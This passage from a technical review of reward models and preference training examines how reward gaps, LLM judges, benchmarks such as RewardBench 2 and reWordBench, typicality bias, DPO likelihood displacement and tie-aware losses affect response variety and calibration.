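The two aims agree when one answer is wrong, and also when people split evenly, as with the dinner question. They conflict when most people prefer one of several valid answers. Which aim is better then depends on whether the minority would be content with the majority's answer, which can't be determined from votes alone. If two correct explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ in clarity and 90% of readers prefer the clearer one, a developer should want a large gap. But if 70% of people prefer roast chicken to lentil curry, a large gap will lead to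 a model that recommends chicken to vegetarians.

### Gaps on comparisons that divide raters

Whichever aim a developer has, a reward model should score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out comparisons. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each comparison and another on each rater's vote as a separate training example.

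The researchers recorded the probability that a reward model assigned to whichever response it favored. The averages for MultiPref were:

| Training labels | Raters agreed | Raters diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Every rater's vote | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Training on every vote made the reward model less confident, but by about the same amount on both kinds of comparison. The model learned from the dissenting votes that people often disagree, but it did not learn which comparisons they disagree on. A developer could get much the same effect by dividing all the scores by a constant.

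With only four raters, some comparisons in each column are probably there by chance, but that can't explain why the columns are so alike. If the majority's true share were spread evenly between 50% and 100% across comparisons, a perfect reward model would average 0.84 where the four raters were unanimous and 0.69 on the rest. The real models showed almost no difference between the two groups.

Another type of reward model, which predicts raters' helpfulness scores, did slightly better on HelpSteer2. When it was trained on combined ratings, its average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.22 where they diverged. However, the gap rose to 1.34 on the comparisons where a large gap is hardest to justify, those in which each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

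Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap predicts disagreement among raters. They calculated how often a comparison with strong preferences on both sides had a smaller gap than one on which raters agreed. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley-Terry models they had trained scored 44% to 49%. Two much larger public reward models did no better. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 49%, and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 40%, which means its gap was usually larger on the comparison that divided raters. The researchers tested these two only on MultiPref because both had trained on parts of HelpSteer2. All of the models still matched individual raters' choices 64% to 68% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

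Part of the result may come from how the researchers defined the two groups. A comparison counted as diverging only if at least one rater had a significant preference, while the agreed group could include comparisons where every rater had only a slight one. The diverging group therefore probably contains more pairs of responses that differ obviously, for example in length, and a reward model is likely to score such responses far apart. This would help explain figures below 50%, but the scores would still be wrong, because a Bradley-Terry gap is supposed to reflect how many people prefer a response, not how different the two responses look.

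The models in this test are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the 8-billion-parameter models didn't learn to recognize divisive comparisons even though their training data included dissenting votes. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models designed to predict disagreement.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge responses, usually by showing the model two responses and asking it to name a winner or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and recorded how often it named a winner.

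| Comparisons | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was less decisive when raters disagreed, except where they disagreed most strongly.

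Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. That is too strict if the judge's job is to predict which response most raters prefer, since many comparisons that divide raters still have a majority favorite. If three raters prefer A and one prefers B, the judge can reasonably predict A. But benchmarks use judges' verdicts to rank language models, so a model can lose points for a valid answer that the judge doesn't favor.

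Developers have to choose how a model should handle underspecified prompts. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the model could ask which Georgia they mean or give both Tbilisi and Atlanta. Zhang and colleagues compared these policies on a public set of underspecified prompts, using a language model to score each response out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Without human ratings of the same responses, we can't tell whether the judge was biased or whether people would also rather get an answer than a question. Either way, developers whose models ask for clarification should expect lower scores.

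The researchers found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They used one of their disagreement-predicting reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts and read them. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, at least one language model asked the user to clarify, and the clarifying response lost in five. On another 21 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favored the complying response every time. These counts are small and come from prompts chosen for being divisive, so they are weak evidence about WildBench as a whole.

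### Comparing scores with average human ratings

Jiang and colleagues compared the human ratings in Infinity-Chat with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. For the ordinary language models, the score was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a response is to the model. They used the average human rating as the standard because answers may have similar averages even when people differ on which they prefer, and similar averages would suggest that the answers are equally good.

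The researchers correlated the difference in a model's scores for a pair of responses with the difference in human ratings. They did this for all 500 pairs, then for subsets containing the pairs that the most raters had called similar in quality and subsets containing the pairs with the most disagreement. The table shows results for some of the models, with each subset containing 65% of the pairs.

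| Model | All 500 pairs | 325 most similar in quality | 325 with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (reward model) | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (reward model) | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (perplexity) | 0.431 | 0.277 | 0.271 |
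| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B (perplexity) | 0.463 | 0.360 | 0.319 |

Correlations fell in both subsets. The correlation for GPT-4o, which the researchers asked to rate overall quality, fell less than most on pairs of similar quality, from 0.239 to 0.204. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges are poorly calibrated when responses are equally good or people disagree, and suggest that this is because developers train them mostly on clearer cases.

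There is a simpler explanation for much of the drop. Picking pairs with similar ratings narrows the range of the ratings, which lowers the correlation by itself. If the full correlation is r and the standard deviation of the human ratings in the subset is a fraction u of its original value, the expected correlation is roughly

u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²).

For the first reward model in the table, r is 0.404. If the ratings in the subset varied half as much, its correlation would fall to about 0.22, almost exactly what Jiang and colleagues found. The formula is only approximate because it assumes a straight-line relationship and the table reports rank correlations. Still, it shows that the correlation can drop without the reward model getting any worse.

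Selecting for disagreement has a similar effect. The average preference is close to zero when votes split evenly between two responses, and a single response's average rating is 3 when raters use all five points of the scale equally often. So the most disputed items also tend to have similar averages, and those averages are noisier because the individual ratings are more spread out.

Jiang and colleagues don't describe a correction for this in their main text. They got consistent results when they chose the subsets in other ways, but any method that picks out similarly rated responses will narrow the range. Some of their high-disagreement subsets of single responses were also very small. The smallest had 15 responses (the top 2% of 750), and a correlation based on so few could easily be off by 0.5.

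A more basic problem is that correlation doesn't measure what concerned Jiang and colleagues, which was that reward models give very different scores to equally good responses. A reward model that scored such responses almost identically, with only tiny random differences, would be ideal for their purpose, but those differences would have no correlation with whatever small differences remained in the human ratings. Comparing the average size of the reward gap on pairs of similar quality with the average on other pairs would have been more informative.

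The evidence from all 500 pairs is stronger. Five of the six reward models had correlations of 0.25 or less, while the perplexity of every one of the 56 language models correlated at 0.31 or more. How predictable a response was to an ordinary language model was therefore a better guide to human preferences than most of the specialized reward models were. This may be true only of the pairs, because for ratings of single responses, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had a correlation of 0.386, about as good as the language models. The results also can't show that reward models do worse on open-ended prompts than on others, because there were no ratings for prompts with one correct answer.

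### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is one of the few benchmarks that directly test whether valid answers score close together. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts, including the one about the rainbow. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts with some help from AI models and checked by hand which responses were correct.

The score for a prompt has two parts. The first requires the reward model to score every valid answer higher than every invalid one. The second requires the margin between the valid and invalid answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring valid answers.

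Suppose a reward model scores the valid answers "red", "green" and "violet" at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the wrong answer "brown" at 0.7. It passes the first part because every valid answer scores above "brown", and the second because the spread among the valid answers is 0.5, smaller than the 0.8 margin between "violet" and "brown". If "violet" scored 1.2, the model would still pass the first part but fail the second, because the spread would be 0.8 and the margin only 0.5.

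Malik and colleagues include the second part because they think reinforcement learning should push a language model more strongly toward correct answers in general than toward any particular one. An accuracy test with one correct response per prompt can't check this.

Among the 21 leading systems that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.6 for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, both language models acting as judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average across the whole benchmark, scored 81.2. These results date from mid-2025, and later systems may score higher.

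Larger reward models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer:

| Developer and base model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama | 67.7 (3B) | 81.2 (8B) |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 67.4 (4B) | 72.9 (8B) |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 | 76.4 (8B) | 88.3 (70B) |

The smaller Skywork models scored above 95 on the Focus subset, which tests whether a response is on topic, so they were not weak in general. The Ties subset has only 102 prompts, so a difference of a few points between two systems could be chance.

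A reward model can score well on Ties and still handle disagreement poorly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 81.8 on Ties, but in Zhang and colleagues' test, the gaps between its rewards did not predict which comparisons would divide raters. Another Gemma-based reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 83.2, but its correlation with human preferences on Infinity-Chat's pairs was only 0.054.

The tests differ in what makes the answers valid. The answers in Ties are short facts that anyone could check, while the responses in MultiPref and Infinity-Chat are often long and differ in detail, format or tone. A reward model can score both "red" and "green" as correct colors of the rainbow without predicting people's preferences, such as who would rather have chicken than curry.

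### How a small gap can remove an answer

Reward gaps matter because reinforcement learning can turn a small one into an overwhelming preference. The usual objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training reached the best possible solution, the probability of each response would be proportional to

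(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r/β),

where r is its reward. For two responses A and B, this means that training multiplies their odds by exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the reward gap between two equally valid answers is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. A language model that started out giving both answers equally often would then give the favored one about 148 times as often as the other. Someone who asked 50 times would probably never see the other answer.

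The imaginary reward model had this same spread between "red" and "violet" and still passed both parts of the Ties test. The benchmark compares score gaps with each other, but the effect of training depends on the size of those gaps relative to β. If the seven colors of the rainbow started out equally likely and their scores were evenly spaced over a range of 0.5, training would raise the top color from 14% of answers to 57% and lower the bottom one to about 0.4%.

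A reward model would cause the same problem even if its scores were calibrated well enough to predict every vote share perfectly. The table shows what would happen to two answers that start with even odds if the gap between their scores exactly matched people's preferences.

| People who prefer A | Reward gap | Odds of A to B when β = 1 | Odds of A to B when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
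| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 62% | 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |

When β is 1, the trained model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it. When β is 0.1, the model almost always gives an answer that people prefer 70:30, and it gives one that they prefer 55:45 seven times out of eight. A developer who wants the model to keep giving several valid answers therefore needs the reward gaps between them to be small compared with β. If β is small, a reward model that predicts vote shares accurately isn't enough.

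The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers often change before training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Training may also stop well short of the optimum, which would make the real change smaller than the formula predicts. Equal scores preserve only the variety that the starting model already has. A model that compares time to a river five times as often as to a thief will still do so after training if both comparisons get equal rewards.

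### Evidence that variety is lost in practice

The Infinity-Chat figures show that language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, but they don't show that reward models are the cause. Jiang and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare them with earlier versions of the same models. They say a full causal analysis was beyond their scope and list pretraining data, alignment training, memorization and contamination as possible sources of this similarity. They also cite earlier studies that linked the loss of variety to alignment training, training on text written by other models, and a lack of variety in the training data.

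One of their results suggests that errors in individual reward models aren't the main cause. They took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt from a pool produced by 25 models, and found that these came from about eight different models on average. If each developer's reward model favored an arbitrary valid answer, training would push different models toward different answers, such as the river for one and the thief for another. Learning from similar text would better explain why they settle on the same answer, and so would a preference that their reward models share because it comes from the raters or from other language models. If most of the reward models do share a preference, reinforcement learning could still be responsible, because it would magnify that preference.

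The sampling method that Jiang and colleagues tried still produced many similar responses. They argue that developers should also address the problem in training, partly so that users don't have to find the right settings themselves.

A developer with access to the model before and after reinforcement learning could test this explanation by sampling several hundred responses to each open-ended prompt from both versions, sorting them by idea and calculating how much the log odds between two ideas had changed. The difference between the reward model's average scores for those ideas, divided by β, predicts that change. If the higher-scoring ideas had gained about as much as predicted, the reward gaps would be a likely cause of the lost variety. If the starting model already gave the same idea nearly every time, changing the reward model would do little to increase variety.

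## Reward models on responses that say the same thing

If two responses both correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, a vote between them can't teach a reward model anything about the capital. Any credit for the right answer raises both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The vote can still affect how the model scores wording, length, order and format, because the responses differ only in those respects.

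A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose it describes each response by a list of features, f, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. One step of training on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − sigmoid(gap)) × (f_chosen − f_rejected).

In a linear reward model, a feature with the same value in both responses has a difference of zero, so training on that pair doesn't change its weight. A neural network also changes its features as it trains, but its loss still depends on the difference between the two rewards, so the effects of whatever the responses share largely cancel.

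The effect on the remaining features depends on how raters choose. If they choose at random, about half the labels raise the weight on length and half lower it, so on average the weight doesn't change. The labels cancel more reliably for common features. After 1,000 random votes between a longer and a shorter response, the fitted reward gap would typically be within about 0.06 of zero. If a rare phrase appeared in one response of only ten pairs, its fitted gap could easily be off by 0.6.

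Suppose raters with no preference about the content choose the longer response 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks like more work. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and collecting more votes won't remove it. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, reinforcement learning could multiply the odds of the longer version by nearly 60. The error can also spread to other comparisons. If the longer responses had 20 extra words and the reward rose linearly with length, 200 extra words would add about 4.1 points to the reward, enough to outweigh a 98:2 preference about content.

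Randomizing the order of the responses turns raters' habit of picking the first one into noise, but it doesn't help with their preferences about length, bullet points or tone. These features are part of the text, so the reward model can learn to reward them.

### Comparisons that most raters call ties

Padmakumar and colleagues tested only 26 near-identical pairs. The closest larger-scale evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also recorded reward gaps on comparisons that most raters had called ties. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it scored higher.

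| Reward model and test data | Raters agreed on a preference | Most raters called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every vote, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority votes, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every vote, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All five models scored the two responses closer together on ties than when raters agreed on a preference. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model, which uses a different scale from the others, had an average gap of 3.48 on ties and 7.33 on agreed preferences. When raters were divided, the gaps were about as large as on agreed preferences, so the models seem to detect ties more easily than disagreement.

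The probabilities for ties are still above 50%, but some of the excess is unavoidable. The measure always uses the higher-scored response, so it can't fall below 50%, and random error in the scores pushes it up. Raters may also have a real preference overall even when most of them vote "tie". If three MultiPref raters declare a tie and the fourth picks A, A's share is 62.5%, counting each tie as half a vote. A prediction of 66% for A would be close to that, but Skywork's average of 76% is harder to justify.

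Language models acting as judges named a winner in 42.6% of the ties in MultiPref and 51.9% of those in HelpSteer2, even though most raters saw no winner in these comparisons. When raters agreed on a preference, the judges named a winner much more often in MultiPref (73.1%), but only about 13 percentage points more often in HelpSteer2.

These results concern responses of equal quality, which may have quite different content. To learn how reward models treat two versions of the same answer, researchers have to reword a response and check how its score changes.

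### Scores for reworded responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) did this with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The researchers altered the items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. They checked how often ten leading reward models from late 2024 still scored the better response higher.

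Accuracy fell for every type of model, including the largest, and some alterations pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to reward the box, the kind of surface cue that the gradient argument predicts. Among the seven models that give numerical scores, the most accurate on the original items lost its lead with 18 of the 28 alterations.

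Paraphrasing is the alteration most relevant to near-identical responses. For an item that asks for two animals that live in the ocean, the paraphrase changes "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin". Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning, because the researchers checked only a small sample.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist such changes. They paraphrased each response in HelpSteer2 and added a penalty to the training loss:

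(score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)².

The second term penalizes the model for scoring two versions of an answer differently, whatever the human rating was. The results below are for α = 10.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy, standard → penalized | Drop after paraphrasing, standard → penalized | Average drop over all alterations, standard → penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
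| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 5.0 → 1.4 points | 15.3 → 7.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 6.6 → 6.4 points | 16.6 → 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 11.8 → 3.9 points | 9.2 → 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 4.9 → 5.5 points | 20.7 → 15.8 points |

The penalty made the model more robust on average, even to alterations that it hadn't seen in training. On paraphrases, it helped a lot in ordinary chat and safety, but hardly at all in reasoning or in Chat Hard, where the better response is less obvious. It also lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On altered items, the penalized model was more accurate than the standard one in every category except safety.

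The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. Responses picked by the penalized model won up to 59% of comparisons against those picked by the standard one. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so human judgments would be stronger evidence. The advantage mostly remained when the researchers compared only responses of almost equal length, with win rates between 52% and 58%.

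reWordBench doesn't directly measure the gap between a response and its own paraphrase. It measures whether the ranking of two different responses survives when both change. A model could move both scores by the same amount and pass, or move them slightly and fail because they were close to begin with. Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the raw scores, even for some alterations that barely affected accuracy. A model whose score for an answer depends on its wording will prefer one of two versions that say the same thing.

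Later work has used the benchmark to test other training methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares its method, Crome, with two alternatives on reward models built from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It likewise attributes the failures to superficial formatting and other accidental features of the training data.

### A bias toward familiar wording

In the length example, raters with no preference about content shared a habit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a habit in real data in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read, so the researchers expected raters to favor typical wording and called this "typicality bias". They measured a response's typicality by its log-likelihood under a base model, which is a language model trained to predict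 text but not trained on preferences.

Their main test used HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. From it they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the response with the higher average log-likelihood per token also got the higher helpfulness score. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

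The more typical response usually won. The fitted weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35 to 0.39, close to the 0.41 in the length example.

The responses in each pair had equal correctness scores but may have differed in content. One might have been clearer or more complete, and good writing may also be easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and cites work in which quality fell at both ends of the likelihood range. Some raters may therefore have been rejecting bad writing instead of favoring familiar phrases. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how familiar the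 wording is while keeping content and clarity fixed.

A second test used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. The preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. The paper's text describes this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest figure is only 1.6 points above, which could be luck with 2,500 pairs. This test is weaker evidence about human preferences because it didn't match the responses on correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

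Language models seem to share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that a judge appears to prefer its own writing because it prefers text it can easily predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Replacing human raters with a language model is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

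Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that typicality bias explains why trained models give such similar answers. If the reward includes α times the log-likelihood of a response, and several responses are otherwise equally good, the best possible solution to the usual training objective gives each one a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favors responses that were already common. If one answer starts out twice as likely as another, a γ of 2 makes it four times as likely as the other.

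The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and odds of 2 to 1 would become about 100 to 1. However, the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token. For responses of 100 tokens, that estimate implies a γ of about 1.06. The measured bias could therefore sharpen the distribution strongly for one-word answers, but would sharpen it much less for long ones.

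Training on example answers doesn't always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained this way can be less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset. It still lists preference training among the causes of reduced variety.

### When training makes both responses less likely

Similar responses can cause a more serious problem in direct preference optimization. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and study where the lost probability goes.

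They first trained small models on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In Gemma-2B, the same training cut the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44 and raised the probability of words such as "Yeah".

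The explanation resembles the one for reward models. A language model has a vector for every word it can produce. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the probability of other words according to how well their vectors match the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction mostly cancels the negative meaning that the two words share. If "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", the difference is slightly positive, which would favor "Yes".

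For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the CHES score. Let H be the sum of the internal vectors that the model produces as it reads a response. Then

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − |H_chosen|².

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses, so a developer can't find the harmful pairs just by looking for similar wording. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer rejected response, so the score partly reflects length.

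In the most worrying result, two models refused unsafe prompts less often after being trained to refuse them. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusing to complying. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a small reward model chose which one to prefer. After training, the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

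Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the labels didn't need to follow a shared cue to cause harm. Training only on pairs of refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs in which both responses complied. Two refusals can still differ a good deal in tone and explanation, so the experiment covers responses that make the same decision, not just paraphrases.

The researchers prevented the drop in the refusal rate by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept comparisons whose labels were informative. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though the filter raised refusals further.

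When a language model's probabilities for two responses both fall, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem during its own training. If its scores for both responses fall by the same amount, the training loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the scores.

Researchers have since confirmed the pattern but have not established its cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute it to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers that observed both probabilities falling, and looks for versions of the loss that avoid this.

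Removing similar pairs may not be best for general training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that its method, which keeps difficult pairs, beat CHES filtering on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges responses. Two other proposed fixes for displacement scored about half as well as ordinary direct preference optimization. Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where the probability may move to equally good responses.

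### Wasted labels and wrong rewards

Near-identical responses probably do little harm to reward models. A model that represents two responses almost identically will give them almost identical scores, whatever weights it has learned. It will also learn little from the pair, because each training step is proportional to the difference between the responses' features. The main cost would then be the money spent on labels. At 50 cents a label, 2,000 near-identical pairs in a dataset of 10,000 would cost $1,000 and teach the model almost nothing about content.

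Other comparisons also reduce how much a reward model learns from a habit that raters share, such as favoring longer responses. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are near-identical and raters choose the longer response in 60% of them. In the rest, content decides the vote 90:10 and length makes no difference. A simple reward model fitted to all the pairs would give the longer response an advantage of about 0.16, compared with 0.41 if it were fitted to the near-identical pairs alone. It would then predict that 54% of raters choose the longer of two near-identical responses. The near-identical pairs influence the length weight more than their number suggests, because content already explains most of the votes in the other pairs, which therefore provide less information about length.

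The first experiment and the results on ties both fit this more reassuring view. The paraphrase results fit it less well, because reward models didn't always score two versions of an answer alike. Even a reward gap of 0.16 would multiply the odds of the longer version by about five if β is 0.1. Wasted labels are probably a more common problem for reward models than wrong rewards, which become a real concern when many raters share a habit or β is small. The evidence of harm is much stronger for direct preference optimization.

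### Minimal pairs

Some comparisons between similar-looking responses are among the most useful in a dataset. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is unsafe in pregnancy" are a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the claim that matters. The shared words cancel in the gradient, so a correct label teaches the reward model about that claim and very little else. If the better response were also longer and better formatted, one label wouldn't show which difference led the rater to choose it.

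Wu and colleagues describe their test as complementary to sensitivity tests, which check whether a score changes when the meaning does. A reward model needs to pass both, because one that ignored every small change would be perfectly robust to paraphrases but would also miss the difference between "safe" and "unsafe". The penalized model lost 4.2 points on the original Chat Hard items, which contain subtle differences. This may be a sign that it misses small changes in meaning, although its accuracy fell in the other categories too.

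A developer who removes every pair above some threshold of embedding similarity will probably discard minimal pairs along with paraphrases. Checking first whether the two responses make the same claims is safer. Minimal pairs need more care in direct preference optimization (DPO), because the model may represent the two responses as very similar even when only one is correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so probability taken from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one.

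## Training on split votes: dropping, ties, margins, soft labels and distributions

A developer who knows how raters split still has to decide what the reward model should learn from their votes. The options range from deleting the comparison to training a separate reward for each rater, and each suits some causes of a split better than others.

### Dropping contested comparisons

The simplest option is to remove contested comparisons and apply the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to the rest, which assumes that a split vote contains no useful training information. This is common in DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 kept only the responses that their reward model scored highest and lowest.

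Chen and colleagues tested the practice of dropping ties on machine translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse, and a similar experiment on summaries gave the same result. This supports dropping pairs of nearly equal quality, although equal BLEURT scores don't mean people would have no preference.

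However, the model trained only on clear pairs was erratic on new tied pairs. Its reward gaps on them had a standard deviation of 13.2, and it usually favored one of the two translations with near certainty. Its training data had included no pairs whose gap should be close to zero. A reward model trained without contested comparisons could fail in the same way on the dinner question.

Dropping comparisons is especially risky when the developer uses the votes to choose which ones to drop. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and the developer keeps only comparisons on which four raters agree. A panel will be unanimous 41% of the time, and 99.6% of the unanimous panels will choose A. The best-fitting reward gap on the remaining data is then 5.5 instead of 1.4. In general, keeping only unanimous panels of n raters multiplies the correct gap by n. Dropping therefore suits responses that the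 developer has identified as near-identical from their content, but it works poorly for prompts with several valid answers.

### Treating a tie as a third outcome

If raters can declare ties, the developer can train on the ties instead of discarding them. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that a judge notices a difference only when it exceeds some threshold, α. If d is the reward gap, their model gives

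P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α),

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With α at 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins),

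where ν controls how common ties are. Ties are most likely in both models when d is 0, so training on a tie pulls the gap toward zero from either side. A single "chosen" label under the Bradley-Terry loss can only push the gap in one direction.

Chen and colleagues put both formulas into DPO. With this change, adding tied pairs no longer hurt performance, and the models did about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs while staying closer to the starting model. The table shows reward gaps on new translations (mean ± standard deviation) for β = 0.1.

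| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

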